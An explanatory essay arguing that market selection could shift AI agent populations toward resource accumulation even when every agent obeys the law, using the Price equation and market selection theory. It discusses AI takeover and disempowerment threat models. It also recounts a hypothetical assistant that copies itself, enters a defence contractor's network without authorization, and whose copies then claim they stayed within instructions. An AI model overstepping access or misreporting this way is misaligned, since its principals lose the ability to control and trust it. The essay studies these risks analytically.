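# Selection pressures favoring resource-accumulating, rule-abiding AI agents

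## What the argument says and the ideas it uses

An AI agent is an AI model, together with its instructions, memory and tools, that works on a task over many steps. It acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. An agent that runs an online shop or manages an advertising budget comes to hold or direct things of value, such as money, computing power, the authority to sign contracts, and a reputation with customers. Accumulation is the growth of those holdings.

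In biology, selection is a change in a population that occurs because some variants persist or multiply more than others. A variant's fitness is the rate at which it persists or multiplies, relative to the others. The argument applies this idea to rule-abiding AI agents, which follow the law and their instructions and do not steal, deceive or coerce. If markets and deployment choices favour agents that gather resources, the agents in use will gather more on average over time, even though all of them behave lawfully. This change in the average is a population shift, and it can happen without any single agent changing its behaviour.

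### The premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Agents differ in how much they gather. Two agents doing the same work may reinvest different fractions of what they earn, or ask for different permissions.
2. Copies resemble their originals. When a developer duplicates or adapts an agent, the new one tends to gather about as much as the old one did.
3. Agents that gather more stay in use longer, or leave more copies, than agents that gather less.
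4. The rules forbid theft, deceit and coercion, but they do not forbid growth.
5. So the population of agents in use shifts toward accumulation, even if every agent in it obeys the rules.

The first three premises are empirical. Each could be true in one market and false in another, and someone with the right records could check. The argument depends most on the third, which is also the easiest to doubt, since a buyer may well prefer an agent that finishes the job and returns the unspent money. The fourth is also empirical, but legislators and principals can change whether it holds. A hard cap on an agent's budget, for example, makes it false for that agent. The conclusion follows from the first three by arithmetic, subject to one condition about what happens during copying.

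Premise 4 explains why enforcing the rules would not stop the shift, but it does not drive the shift. If the authorities caught and removed every agent that steals or lies, the remaining agents would all be compliant but would still differ in how much they gather, so selection among them would continue. None of the premises concerns what an agent wants. An agent that reinvests most of its revenue because it follows a template counts the same as one that wants to grow.

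### Lewontin's conditions and what gets copied

The first three premises are a special case of the geneticist Richard Lewontin's general conditions for evolution. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals in a population differ (variation), different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential propagation), and parents pass on fitness to their offspring to some degree (heredity). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. In a 1985 restatement, quoted in the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin instead described heredity as offspring resembling their parents in their traits. The later wording suits AI agents better, because premise 2 is about passing on a trait (how much an agent gathers), and success enters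 only in premise 3.

Lewontin's 1970 paper deliberately leaves the mechanism of inheritance open, so traits can be passed on through genes or culture. Lewontin also argues that selection doesn't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. By the same reasoning, the mix of AI agents can change even if they aren't competing for a fixed stock of customers or computing power, as long as one design spreads faster than another while both are growing.

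Several things can play the role of genes in this argument, and some copy traits more accurately than others. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, can be copied exactly, like any other file. A system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any request, is just as easy to copy and can be moved from one model to another. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, bred a population of agents by copying only their prompts. One company can also imitate the set-up of another's agent, meaning its tools, memory, permissions and spending limits, without seeing its code. Firms pass on their ways of working too, as they grow and as competitors copy them.

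Heredity here requires only that each version resemble the one before, so looser forms of copying count too. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked last time.

It matters which part of the system carries the trait. If the habit of reinvesting belongs to a company's budget policy, copying the model's weights will not copy the habit. Selection can also favor a trait at one level and work against it at another. Lewontin gives the example of a mutant particle in the mould *Aspergillus* that crowds out the normal particle inside the cell, but kills any mould that carries only the mutant form. An agent set-up that keeps winning larger budgets inside a company could likewise spread from department to department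 while causing the company to fail. Whether accumulation spreads overall would then depend on how fast companies fail compared with how fast the set-up spreads within them.

### The arithmetic of a population shift

Two equations make the reasoning exact. Let $q_i$ be the share of the population that belongs to type $i$, let $w_i$ be that type's fitness, and let $\bar{w}$ be the average fitness. The replicator equation, in its step-by-step form, gives the type's share in the next round:

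$$q_i' = q_i \frac{w_i}{\bar{w}}$$

In words, a type gains share if its fitness is above average and loses share if it is below. The continuous-time version is $dq_i/dt = q_i(f_i - \bar{f})$, where $f_i$ is the type's growth rate and $\bar{f}$ is the average. Both versions only change the shares of existing types and don't introduce new ones.

The Price equation follows the average of a trait instead of the shares of types. It is the work of George Price, a former Manhattan Project chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London. Write $z_i$ for the trait value of type $i$, here how much it gathers, and $\Delta z_i$ for the difference between type $i$ and its own descendants. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, starts from the new average minus the old one and splits the difference into two sums:

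$$\Delta\bar{z} = \sum (\Delta q_i)\, z_i + \sum q_i'\, (\Delta z_i)$$

The first sum holds the traits fixed and lets the shares move. The second takes the new shares as given and lets the traits move. Substituting the replicator rule for the shares turns this into the usual form:

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

The covariance term represents selection and is positive when the types with more of the trait also have higher fitness. The other term, a fitness-weighted average, covers everything that changes the trait between an original and its copies. For AI agents, that would include retraining, an edited prompt or a new spending limit.

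In a small example of the equation, the trait is an agent's retention rate, the share of its earnings that it reinvests. Two designs start in equal numbers.

| Design | Share now | Retention rate | Copies left per agent | Share next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-retention | 50% | 0.2 | 1 | 40% |
| High-retention | 50% | 0.8 | 1.5 | 60% |

The average retention rate begins at 0.50. Average fitness is 1.25, so the high-retention design's share rises to 0.5 × 1.5 / 1.25, or 60 per cent. The average retention rate therefore rises to 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56, although no agent has changed. The Price equation gives the same result. The covariance is 0.70 (the average of fitness times retention rate) minus 0.625 (average fitness times average retention rate), or 0.075. Dividing this by the average fitness of 1.25 gives a rise of 0.06. The equation's second term is zero because every copy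 has exactly the same retention rate as its original.

Now suppose the developer lowers the high-retention design's reinvestment rate whenever it makes a copy, so that the next round's agents reinvest 0.7 where their originals reinvested 0.8. Selection still contributes 0.075, but the second term is now 0.5 × 1.5 × (−0.1), or −0.075, and the two cancel. The average stays at 0.50 even though the high-retention design has spread just as before. The conclusion that the population shifts toward accumulation therefore holds only if changes during copying lower the average by less than selection raises it.

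Without trimming, the ratio of the high-retention design to the other grows by half in every round. After five rounds the high-retention design makes up 88 per cent of the population and the average retention rate is 0.73; after ten rounds the figures are 98 per cent and 0.79. The average cannot pass 0.8 unless someone introduces a design that retains more. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, shows that the selection term equals the slope of fitness against the trait multiplied by the variance of the trait, so selection weakens as the population becomes uniform.

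Critics have compared the Price equation to the footballer's advice that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents, which is true but unhelpful. Gardner accepts that the equation predicts nothing by itself but defends it as a definition of selection. Frank adds that the equation in its abstract form does not contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds. The ten-round projection above depends on the further assumption that the stipulated fitness values stay at 1 and 1.5 however common each design becomes. Algebra cannot settle premise 3, that real agents that retain more also leave more copies.

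The covariance also measures association, whatever its cause. Even if buyers care only about competence and never look at an agent's holdings, accumulation will rise if competent agents are also acquisitive. Accumulation is then a correlated trait, one that changes because it is associated with another trait under selection.

### From firms to AI agents

Economists worked out most of this reasoning for companies long before anyone applied it to software. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms facing an uncertain future cannot know which action will maximise profit, but that the market keeps firms that happen to make a profit and removes firms that make losses. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. If the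 petrol moved to a different road, the pattern of travel would change, although no traveller had changed course. In the same way, the typical firm can change while each actual firm stays as it was. Winter and Nelson (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, turned the idea into simulations in which profitable firms grow and others search for better methods or imitate their competitors. Success made further success more likely, so a few firms tended to outgrow the rest even in an industry that began with many firms of equal size. This tendency was weaker where firms searched mainly by imitating. Four decades later, Hendrycks applied Lewontin's conditions to AI, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restated the argument, counting as selfish any trait that expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans.

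The analogy with biology is loose in ways that matter for AI agents. Nelson (1995) notes in *Recent Evolutionary Theorizing About Economic Change* that firms have no natural size or life span, so the importance of a practice depends on the size of the firms that follow it, not just their number. The same holds for agents. If each high-retention agent in the example controlled ten times as much money as each low-retention one, then 60 per cent of the agents would control about 94 per cent of the money. Firms can also change their own routines, whereas animals cannot change their genes, so the second term of the Price equation matters more for firms.

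Selection in financial markets does not require copying. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, study how trading moves wealth from some decision rules to others, and they find no clear counterpart to genetic transmission in that process. For agents that hold money, then, the shares in the replicator equation can be shares of wealth instead of shares of the number of agents. In their history of the field, Blume and Easley also report a result by Dutta and Radner that firms which maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay will almost surely fail in finite time, while firms following other rules have some chance of lasting. This is a reason for caution in guessing what selection favours, because the policy that serves the owners best may not be the one that survives.

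Hendrycks expects the winning AI agents to bend the rules. He reasons that an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will usually do better. The argument about rule-abiding agents is Hendrycks's argument without that prediction, which makes it more modest. Even if auditors caught every cheat, so that rule-bending agents lost their advantage, lawful agents that gather more resources would keep theirs. On whether either process is under way, Pilgrim and colleagues observe that the debate about evolving AI has so far been largely abstract.

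### One powerful agent or a large combined share

The selection argument requires many agents, since a population of one has no variation to select from. It does not require an escape, a plan or a moment at which control passes from people to machines. This distinguishes it from the more familiar fear that a single AI system will leap ahead of all others, escape its developers' control and take over. Hendrycks thinks that scenario unlikely because it assumes an almost overnight jump in ability before other capable agents have spread. He expects many agents to spread gradually and improve at particular tasks. An evaluator can judge whether a system might seize power by examining that system's abilities and behaviour. Testing whether selection favours accumulation means comparing many agents and recording what each one gathers and how often people keep or copy it, because a population could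 shift towards accumulation even if every agent in it were certified as law-abiding.

Whether one agent grows powerful is therefore a separate question from whether AI agents together come to hold more than humans do. Ten thousand agents with 0.006 per cent of an economy's wealth each would together hold 60 per cent of it. A single agent with 5 per cent might be the largest holder in the economy even if humans held the other 95 per cent.

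The five steps of the argument concern the mix of agents in use, so they do not by themselves settle either question. In the worked example, the average retention rate could rise to 0.79 while people still held nearly everything, either because there were few agents or because the agents' principals collected the gains. To conclude that AI agents would come to hold a majority share, the argument also needs the premise that their holdings as a group grow faster than people's.

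## What a rule-abiding agent can gather, and who owns it

Many people would reject that premise because AI agents own nothing under present law. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot hold title to money, land or shares. The money it spends from an account belongs to the account holder, and the profit from a shop it runs belongs to the shop's owner.

Ownership and control are often separate, however. A fund manager may own almost none of the money in the fund and still decide which companies receive it. An agent can likewise accumulate resources that it directs but does not own. The objection does show that somebody else has a claim on the gains, who may be the agent's principal or the developer that supplies the model and charges for its use.

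### Budgets, accounts and companies

The simplest resource an agent can direct is a delegated budget. A marketing department might let an agent spend $10,000 a month on advertisements and raise the limit if sales go up. An agent can also operate a bank account or digital wallet in its principal's name, which gives it some control over income as well as spending. It can also run a company that people own. A principal can cut a budget quickly, but taking back control of a company is harder once the agent manages its suppliers, prices and records.

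Company law places some limits on this. Delaware requires corporate directors to be natural persons, so an AI agent cannot sit on the board, although a human director can still follow its recommendations. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise decentralised autonomous organisations by statute, which are run partly or wholly by software. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) consider a company run by AI a modest step from these statutes and propose a legal form for it, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp.

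### The A-corp proposal

Arbel and colleagues want to solve a problem of liability. They imagine a household in 2030 whose AI assistant offers to speed up the internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later FBI agents arrive, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. Some of the AIs involved no longer exist, and the rest report that they stayed within their instructions. A court would need to know which person was responsible for the act. It would also need a way to penalise the AIs themselves, since no human had chosen the act or noticed it.

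Tracing agents to people is already difficult. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could link the site's 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human principals, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government.

An A-corp would be a legal person that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, and they could lose what they had invested if the A-corp caused harm. They would give an AI manager a cryptographic key, and no act would bind the A-corp without valid credentials. The manager could issue narrower permissions to other AIs, such as a token for purchases of up to $100, and each purchase would leave a signed record.

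Penalties would work on an A-corp because it would have something to lose. Arbel and colleagues' resource constraint thesis holds that an AI agent needs resources to pursue any goal, and computing power to run at all. A fine therefore reduces what the agent can do, whether or not the agent feels anything about it. They also expect selection to help, because A-corps that hand their keys to AIs with other goals run out of money. The scheme depends on A-corps accumulating assets, since a court has nothing to seize from one without them. Arbel and colleagues count it as an advantage that AIs would have a lawful way to build up assets, because this makes going rogue less attractive.

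The gains would belong to the human owners, who could take all the assets as dividends and wind the company up. Arbel and colleagues suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might rationally let the AIs spend some of the company's assets on their own goals instead, as a kind of salary. How much the owner leaves in the company determines how fast its holdings compound.

The worry is that successful A-corps would become an AI oligarchy that controls much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that, without A-corps, there is a good chance that the returns from automating human work will go to the few companies that develop and own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone. Such a tax might distort behaviour less than a tax on people does, because an AI may have no leisure to choose over work. Voters could also bar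 AIs from critical sectors, or let A-corps grow only as they build a record of trustworthy conduct.

This is a reasonable answer about income but a weaker one about control, since a tax on profits leaves the AI manager in charge of everything that remains. The suggestion about trustworthy conduct would also strengthen the selection argument, because if the law let A-corps expand in proportion to their record of good behaviour, the largest ones would be those that had both kept the rules and grown.

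### Capability, money and computing power

An agent's holdings matter more when they help it acquire more. In the feedback loop that AI safety researchers discuss most, a capable agent strikes better deals and earns money, which buys computing power that makes it more capable. Reid and colleagues trace this loop to *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) and cite a bargaining experiment as evidence that more capable agents strike better deals.

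In that experiment, from *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025), nine language models haggled over real products, including cars, houses and electronics. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other. The seller knew an estimated wholesale cost and tried to keep the price up, while the buyer knew the retail price and its own budget. Most models earned about 9.6 times as much profit as the weakest seller, GPT-3.5, and the best, GPT-4.1, earned 13.3 times as much. The seller's skill affected the discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, while changing the seller moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying.

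These models are now old, and the multiples partly reflect how thin GPT-3.5's margins were. The link between size and skill may last longer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models got better prices in both roles. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest negotiator overall, but it closed fewer deals than average, and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 earned the most total profit. Some agents also overspent their budgets or sold below cost, so one benefit to the user of a better model is that it obeys these limits.

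Zhu and colleagues treat the gains and losses as belonging to the users, so the loop continues only if somebody spends the proceeds on more computing power. It stops if the principal keeps the profit. Reinvesting means paying a cloud provider or a model developer for the improvement, so some of the gain passes to them each time round.

Developers and large firms may also have their own feedback loop. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) describe how a dominant firm could use its private data to make its agents more capable, attract more users with them, and so collect more data. They add that the companies that control access to software, payments and cloud computing can decide how useful anyone else's agent is. Falling AI prices could weaken these advantages by letting small firms do what once took a large staff.

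Tomašev and colleagues suspect that having the best agent may be a bigger advantage than having the best human negotiator is today, because agents can bargain far more often. They propose giving every user the same amount of a special currency that agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power and data access. Regular new allocations would stop early winners from relying on their winnings alone. They concede that a more capable agent might still bid more cleverly with the same amount.

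### Reputation and repeated trade

A good reputation can grow in a similar way. Customers choose an agent with a strong record, their business adds to the record, and the longer record attracts more customers. Reid and colleagues warn that this can entrench an agent regardless of the quality of its work. They treat it as one form of substrate capture, in which some agents gain outsized influence over the infrastructure that all the agents share, and that influence reinforces their advantage. This substrate includes marketplaces, rating systems, tool directories and informal conventions.

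Reid and colleagues say that nobody has yet observed such capture at scale. Agents already build much of the infrastructure, though writing tools is far from controlling a market. Among tools published through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software, the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6 per cent in early 2025 to 62 per cent a year later.

The best evidence on whether repeated trade concentrates business suggests that it does not. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes a market in which 25 agents bought and sold tasks such as coding and data analysis. The agents used five different models, and each had one of five specialist skills. In every round, an agent received tasks from its principal, chose a contractor from sealed bids, inspected the finished work and decided how much of the agreed price to pay, with a minimum of half. The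 researchers ran the market for 24 rounds and repeated it ten times.

Over those rounds the trading network grew more connected and less concentrated. Wealth was also more even than when agents did all their own tasks. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to nearly 1 when one agent has everything, was 0.33 with trade and 0.42 without it. Agents tended to form two-way relationships with partners they knew, but no small group took over the market.

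The design made a takeover unlikely. Skills were private, so no agent could learn every trade. An agent could pay for a stronger assistant on a particular job, but it could not use its earnings to replace the model it ran on. Agents therefore had few ways to turn money into greater capability. Liu and colleagues also built one of the selection argument's premises into the rules by removing the poorest agent and copying the richest every six rounds. The experiment can show what such a rule leads to, but not whether real markets follow one.

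Agents with better reputations, meaning those that had paid their contractors a larger share of the agreed price, tended to finish richer, with a correlation of 0.438. That correlation accounts for about a fifth of the variation in wealth, and the cause could run in either direction, since a rich agent can better afford to pay in full. The sign of the correlation matters more to the selection argument than its size. Because it was positive in this market, a rule that copied the richest agents would tend to copy the fair payers too.

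Who benefits from a reputation depends on what it is attached to. If it is attached to a marketplace account, the principal can replace the model and keep the rating. If customers trust a particular model, its developer gains from every agent that runs on it. One of Liu and colleagues' variations suggests that this can happen. When agents could see which model family their trading partners belonged to, trade between families fell sharply, although neither the quality of the work nor the agents' wealth improved as expected.

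### Authority over who gets work

An agent that decides who receives work or money can use the position to keep it. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested the effect of such authority by itself. They set up worlds of six identical agents that needed energy to keep running. Each agent started with 38 units and lost 3 a day, plus a small charge for every call to its model. The agents could create new energy only by solving cybersecurity puzzles. Three puzzles were available each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. The agents could talk, vote and give one another energy, and nobody told them what strategy to follow.

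In half of the twelve main worlds, the agents elected a leader who assigned the puzzles. In the other half they held the same elections, but the winner had no power and the system assigned the puzzles at random. Giving the leader real power made the agents more unequal, raising Zhang and Shang's index, which averages the Gini coefficients for puzzles received and energy held, by 0.085. Almost all of the difference came from energy, perhaps because the rewards varied so much that which puzzles an agent received mattered more than how many.

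The leaders with real power gave themselves more work and held office somewhat longer. The most frequent officeholder held 55 per cent of the terms, against 45 per cent where the office had no power. The agents' messages show one way authority can bring more authority. Candidates in the worlds with real power made ten promises of puzzles to particular agents, and three times an agent traded its vote for a puzzle and received the puzzle. Candidates made no such promises where the winner had nothing to hand out.

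Authority also benefited the group. When leaders assigned the work, puzzles went unassigned on fewer days, and the longest time any agent went without work was a day and a half shorter. A principal who runs a team of agents might therefore have good reasons to give one of them this power and accept some inequality.

The evidence for this result is limited. The effect only just met the statistical threshold that Zhang and Shang had set in advance (p = 0.025). The agents solved 62 puzzles across all twelve worlds and lasted an average of 11 of the 25 days, so the differences in energy come from a small number of successes. The agents also had no principals, so they kept whatever they gained. A company could instead take the energy back each evening, leaving the leader with only its job.

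Need was only part of what drove the competition. In four further worlds, running out of energy had no consequences. The agents there almost stopped giving one another energy, but they kept contesting elections and made 36 promises of work.

### Influence over the rules

A rule-abiding agent can still help change the rules. If wealth buys influence over legislators, its largest holders can lobby against caps on growth, so accumulation helps keep the selection argument's fourth premise true.

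*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points to the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to shape policy and public attitudes. That campaign was dishonest, but a scrupulous agent could still use the ordinary tools of lobbying. A company could also lobby on its behalf. Companies that build AI already have a reason to oppose some kinds of regulation to protect future profits, and a company that earns money through its agents has the same reason to defend their freedom to operate.

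Agents can also influence policy themselves. Sharp and colleagues foresee well-funded groups using large numbers of agents to flood public consultations, though they note that cheap agents could equally help citizens' groups draft policy and run campaigns. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. An agent in that position could affect the law without lying, through its choice of which options to include in a draft.

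Technical standards offer another route. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to join the standards bodies and consultations that shape how agents identify and check one another, since an organisation has few other ways to affect agents it does not run. Their aim is safety, but a firm with a seat on the committee can also press for a standard that suits its own products. Informal habits can also act as standards once so many agents follow them that newcomers must follow them too.

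Loopholes are harder to classify. In the story of the slow internet connection, the AIs used default passwords on networks that were technically open to them, and the FBI still called it a felony. A rule-abiding agent would have to avoid this. Other loopholes are lawful. If a statute barred AI agents from owning companies, an agent could comply and still make every decision for a company owned by a human who never intervened. A principal can forbid such manoeuvres in the agent's instructions, but the principal often profits from them.

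The reply to the worry about AI oligarchy relies on people keeping the power to tax and regulate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have served their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would need them less, much as some oil-rich states can ignore their people. Taxing A-corps and sharing out the proceeds would then protect people's incomes but also make them dependent on a government with less reason to listen to them. This argument is based on history, and a democracy with secure elections may hold up better than an oil monarchy. Still, it shows that taxing and sharing the proceeds will work only if people's votes continue to influence the government.

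### Growing richer while deciding less

Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for a future in which people keep considerable wealth and purchasing power but lose influence over the economy relative to AI. About 60 per cent of American GDP now goes to labour. If AI systems did the work instead, that share would fall towards zero, although people might still receive income from investments or the state.

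Suppose an economy grows from 100 units to 1,000, while the part that people direct grows from 90 to 300. People direct more than three times as much, but their share falls from 90 per cent to 30. Rising prosperity could hide the change. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this loss of share from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or markets stop supplying what they require.

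AI agents could come to hold more than humans do without disobeying anyone. Each company may hand its purchasing or investment decisions to an agent that follows its instructions faithfully, because the company's rivals have done so and are saving money. The agents don't have to own anything, since the gains can go to shareholders and developers even when agents make the decisions. Whether AI agents come to own more than humans do and whether they come to control more are therefore separate questions, and the answers could differ.

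Shareholders leave decisions to managers but arguably keep control because they can dismiss the managers. By this reasoning, the number of decisions agents make matters less than whether people can take those decisions back. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could do so easily. AI work may become too fast and complex to supervise, and companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to those that did not.

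Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the change directly, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. They also list legal limits, such as a ban on AI ownership of assets. That ban would do little about relative disempowerment, since people could own most of the wealth throughout. Requiring human oversight of critical decisions would address it more directly, but companies would have a strong incentive to evade the rule, and countries that adopted it could fall behind those that did not. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard such limits mostly as stopgaps.

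## How reinvestment gives the thriftiest agents the largest share

Laws about what agents may own or decide limit how much they control at a given moment, but their shares then change according to how fast their holdings grow. An agent that keeps more of its earnings has more to invest in the next round. Over enough rounds, the agent with the fastest growth ends up holding nearly everything, even if its growth rate is only slightly higher than the others'.

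### The arithmetic of unequal growth

Suppose every agent earns 5 per cent a period on the money it directs. One type has a retention rate of 1, meaning that it reinvests all its earnings, so its holdings grow by 5 per cent a period. The other type pays 40 per cent of its earnings to its principal and grows by 3 per cent. If the fully reinvesting type starts with 1 per cent of the wealth, the other has 99 times as much, and the ratio between them changes by a factor of 1.05/1.03 every period. They are level when

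$$\left(\frac{1.05}{1.03}\right)^t = 99, \qquad t = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln(1.05/1.03)} \approx 239$$

If the return is 25 per cent and the paying type reinvests only a fifth of it, that type's wealth grows by 5 per cent per period, while the fully reinvesting type's grows by 25 per cent. The fully reinvesting type then holds more than half of all wealth after about 27 periods.

| Growth rates | Share after 10 periods | After 27 | After 40 | After 100 | After 239 |
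|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% against 3% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 6.5% | 50% |
| 25% against 5% | 5.5% | 53% | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The speed of the crossover depends on the gap between the growth rates, and raising both rates equally does not make it come sooner. If the two types grew at 25 and 23 per cent, the crossover would take about 285 periods, longer than at 5 and 3 per cent.

The slower type keeps growing while this happens. At 3 per cent a period, its holdings reach about 1,170 times their original size by period 239. It has also paid its principals throughout, so they might see no reason to complain.

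How long this takes depends on the length of a period. If a period is a year, 239 periods is longer than most companies last, and no growth rate stays fixed for that long. If an agent can complete a round of investment in a week, 27 periods is about six months. Returns also tend to fall as holdings grow. For example, a shop that already serves everyone in town has little use for more capital. AI agents may reach that limit later than people do, since money can buy more copies of an agent and each copy can take on more work. In the simulated labour market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), letting agents be copied and do many jobs at once increased inequality, though a wider variety of jobs partly offset this by letting agents specialise.

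### The market selection hypothesis

The example assumes the growth rates, but economists have also asked which investors' wealth will grow fastest when they all trade with one another. They started from Alchian's 1950 argument about firms. Milton Friedman sharpened it in 1953, arguing that a business that happens to maximise its returns will acquire the resources to expand, while one that does not will lose resources. In 1964 Paul Cootner applied the idea to the stock market. He reasoned that traders who forecast better than average would accumulate wealth, and that as their wealth grew, their forecasts would have more influence on the price.

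Blume and Easley named this the market selection hypothesis. It sounded convincing for decades before Alvaro Sandroni first proved a version of it, for one kind of economy, in 2000. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended his result. It requires complete markets, in which traders can buy or sell a claim on every possible event, and total resources that stay between fixed limits. Under those conditions, whether a trader survives in the long run depends only on its patience and the accuracy of its beliefs, not on its appetite for risk.

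The survey by Blume and Easley combines patience and accuracy in a single number, the survival index. In the simplest case the same probabilities apply in every period, and trader $i$'s index is

$$s_i = \log \beta_i - I_\rho(\rho^i), \qquad I_\rho(\rho^i) = \sum_s \rho_s \log\frac{\rho_s}{\rho^i_s}$$

The discount factor $\beta_i$ is the weight the trader gives to consumption next period compared with consumption now. It lies between 0 and 1, so its logarithm is negative, and the logarithm is closer to zero for a more patient trader. Outcome $s$ has true probability $\rho_s$, and the trader gives it probability $\rho^i_s$. The sum $I_\rho(\rho^i)$, called relative entropy, measures how far the trader's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero if the two match exactly and positive otherwise. A perfectly accurate trader who valued consumption next period as much as consumption now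 would score zero, and every other trader scores less.

Consumption falls towards zero for any trader whose index is below the highest in the market. If only one trader has the highest index, it ends up with almost everything.

The reason is easiest to see for traders with logarithmic utility, who value each doubling of consumption equally. Such a trader spends the fraction $1-\beta_i$ of its wealth each period and reinvests the rest. It divides the reinvested money among claims on the possible outcomes in proportion to the probability it assigns to each. When outcome $s$ occurs, its wealth is multiplied by $\beta_i\rho^i_s/q_s$, where $q_s$ is the market price of a claim on that outcome. All traders face the same prices, so $q_s$ cancels in the ratio of any two traders' wealth, and the logarithm of that ratio changes by $s_i - s_j$ per period on average. This difference in their indices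 accumulates over time, while good and bad luck even out.

In the table below, one outcome has a true probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4.

| Trader | Share of wealth reinvested | Probability it believes | log β | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 95% | 0.6 | −0.051 | 0 | −0.051 |
| Thrifty, slightly wrong | 98% | 0.5 | −0.020 | 0.020 | −0.040 |
| Thrifty, badly wrong | 98% | 0.4 | −0.020 | 0.081 | −0.101 |

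Among equally accurate traders, the one that saves the most takes over the market. A trader with slightly wrong beliefs can also take over if its extra saving outweighs its mistake, and prices then settle at levels that reflect those mistaken beliefs.

Agents can gain a larger share this way without breaking any rule. Each trade is voluntary and both parties expect to benefit, so an auditor who examined every transaction would find nothing to object to. The losers either spend more of their wealth or pay too much for claims on events that are less likely than they think.

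Accuracy may also matter less than thrift among agents that are good at learning. Blume and Easley show that a trader who must estimate more unknown quantities than a rival will eventually vanish even if both learn the truth, but the gap between them grows only with the logarithm of time. A difference in saving widens the gap by the same amount every period. If AI agents all learn reasonably well, differences in how much they save should therefore become decisive long before differences in how fast they learn.

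### The Kelly rule for bet sizes

Saving settles how much an agent invests, but it must also choose how much to risk on each opportunity. The Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956, gives the bet size that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. As Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) set out in *KellyBench*, a bettor with a probability $p$ of winning, and a profit of $r$ for each unit staked if it wins, should stake this fraction of its wealth:

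$$f^* = \frac{rp-(1-p)}{r}$$

With a 60 per cent chance of winning at even odds, the rule is to stake 20 per cent. Wealth then grows by about 2 per cent per bet in the long run. Staking 40 per cent slowly shrinks wealth, even though each bet is favourable. Staking everything gives the highest expected winnings on any single bet, but the first loss leaves nothing to stake.

The connection with the survival index becomes clear when the growth rate is written as a difference between two relative entropies:

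$$g = D(p^* \,\|\, q) - D(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

$p^*$ is the true probabilities, $q$ the ones implied by the odds, and $p$ the bettor's own. $D$ is the same measure of error as in the survival index. Wealth grows only if the bettor's probabilities are closer to the truth than the odds are. Two bettors who face the same odds share the term that contains $q$, so the difference in their growth equals the difference in their errors.

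In an asset market, the odds change because prices depend on who is trading and how rich they are. Blume and Easley find that a version of the rule still holds. The trader that saves at the highest rate and spreads its investments according to the true probabilities has the highest expected growth in wealth share. They also apply this result to fixed rules that aren't derived from anyone's preferences, so it would apply to an agent whose company forbids withdrawals.

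Professional gamblers usually stake less than the Kelly formula recommends. Bill Benter, who built a computer system for betting on Hong Kong horse races, staked only a fraction of the recommended amount because his probability estimates could be wrong. An AI agent that overestimates the accuracy of its forecasts will bet too much, and may lose its capital even if it is thrifty.

### Evidence from AI agents

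Economists developed this theory for human investors, and its application to AI agents is still mostly an inference. The closest direct test is *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026). Three copies of Claude Opus 4.8 bet against one another for 40 rounds, with the winners dividing the pool. Each agent received its own signal about the same random event. One signal was always right, another was wrong 10 per cent of the time and the third 25 per cent. In all five runs, the agent with the reliable signal finished with at least 99.9 per cent of the wealth.

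The theory predicts a result this extreme. By Qian's measure of information, the best-informed agent's advantage over the next best was 0.325 per round. Over 40 rounds that would turn equal holdings into a ratio of more than 400,000 to 1.

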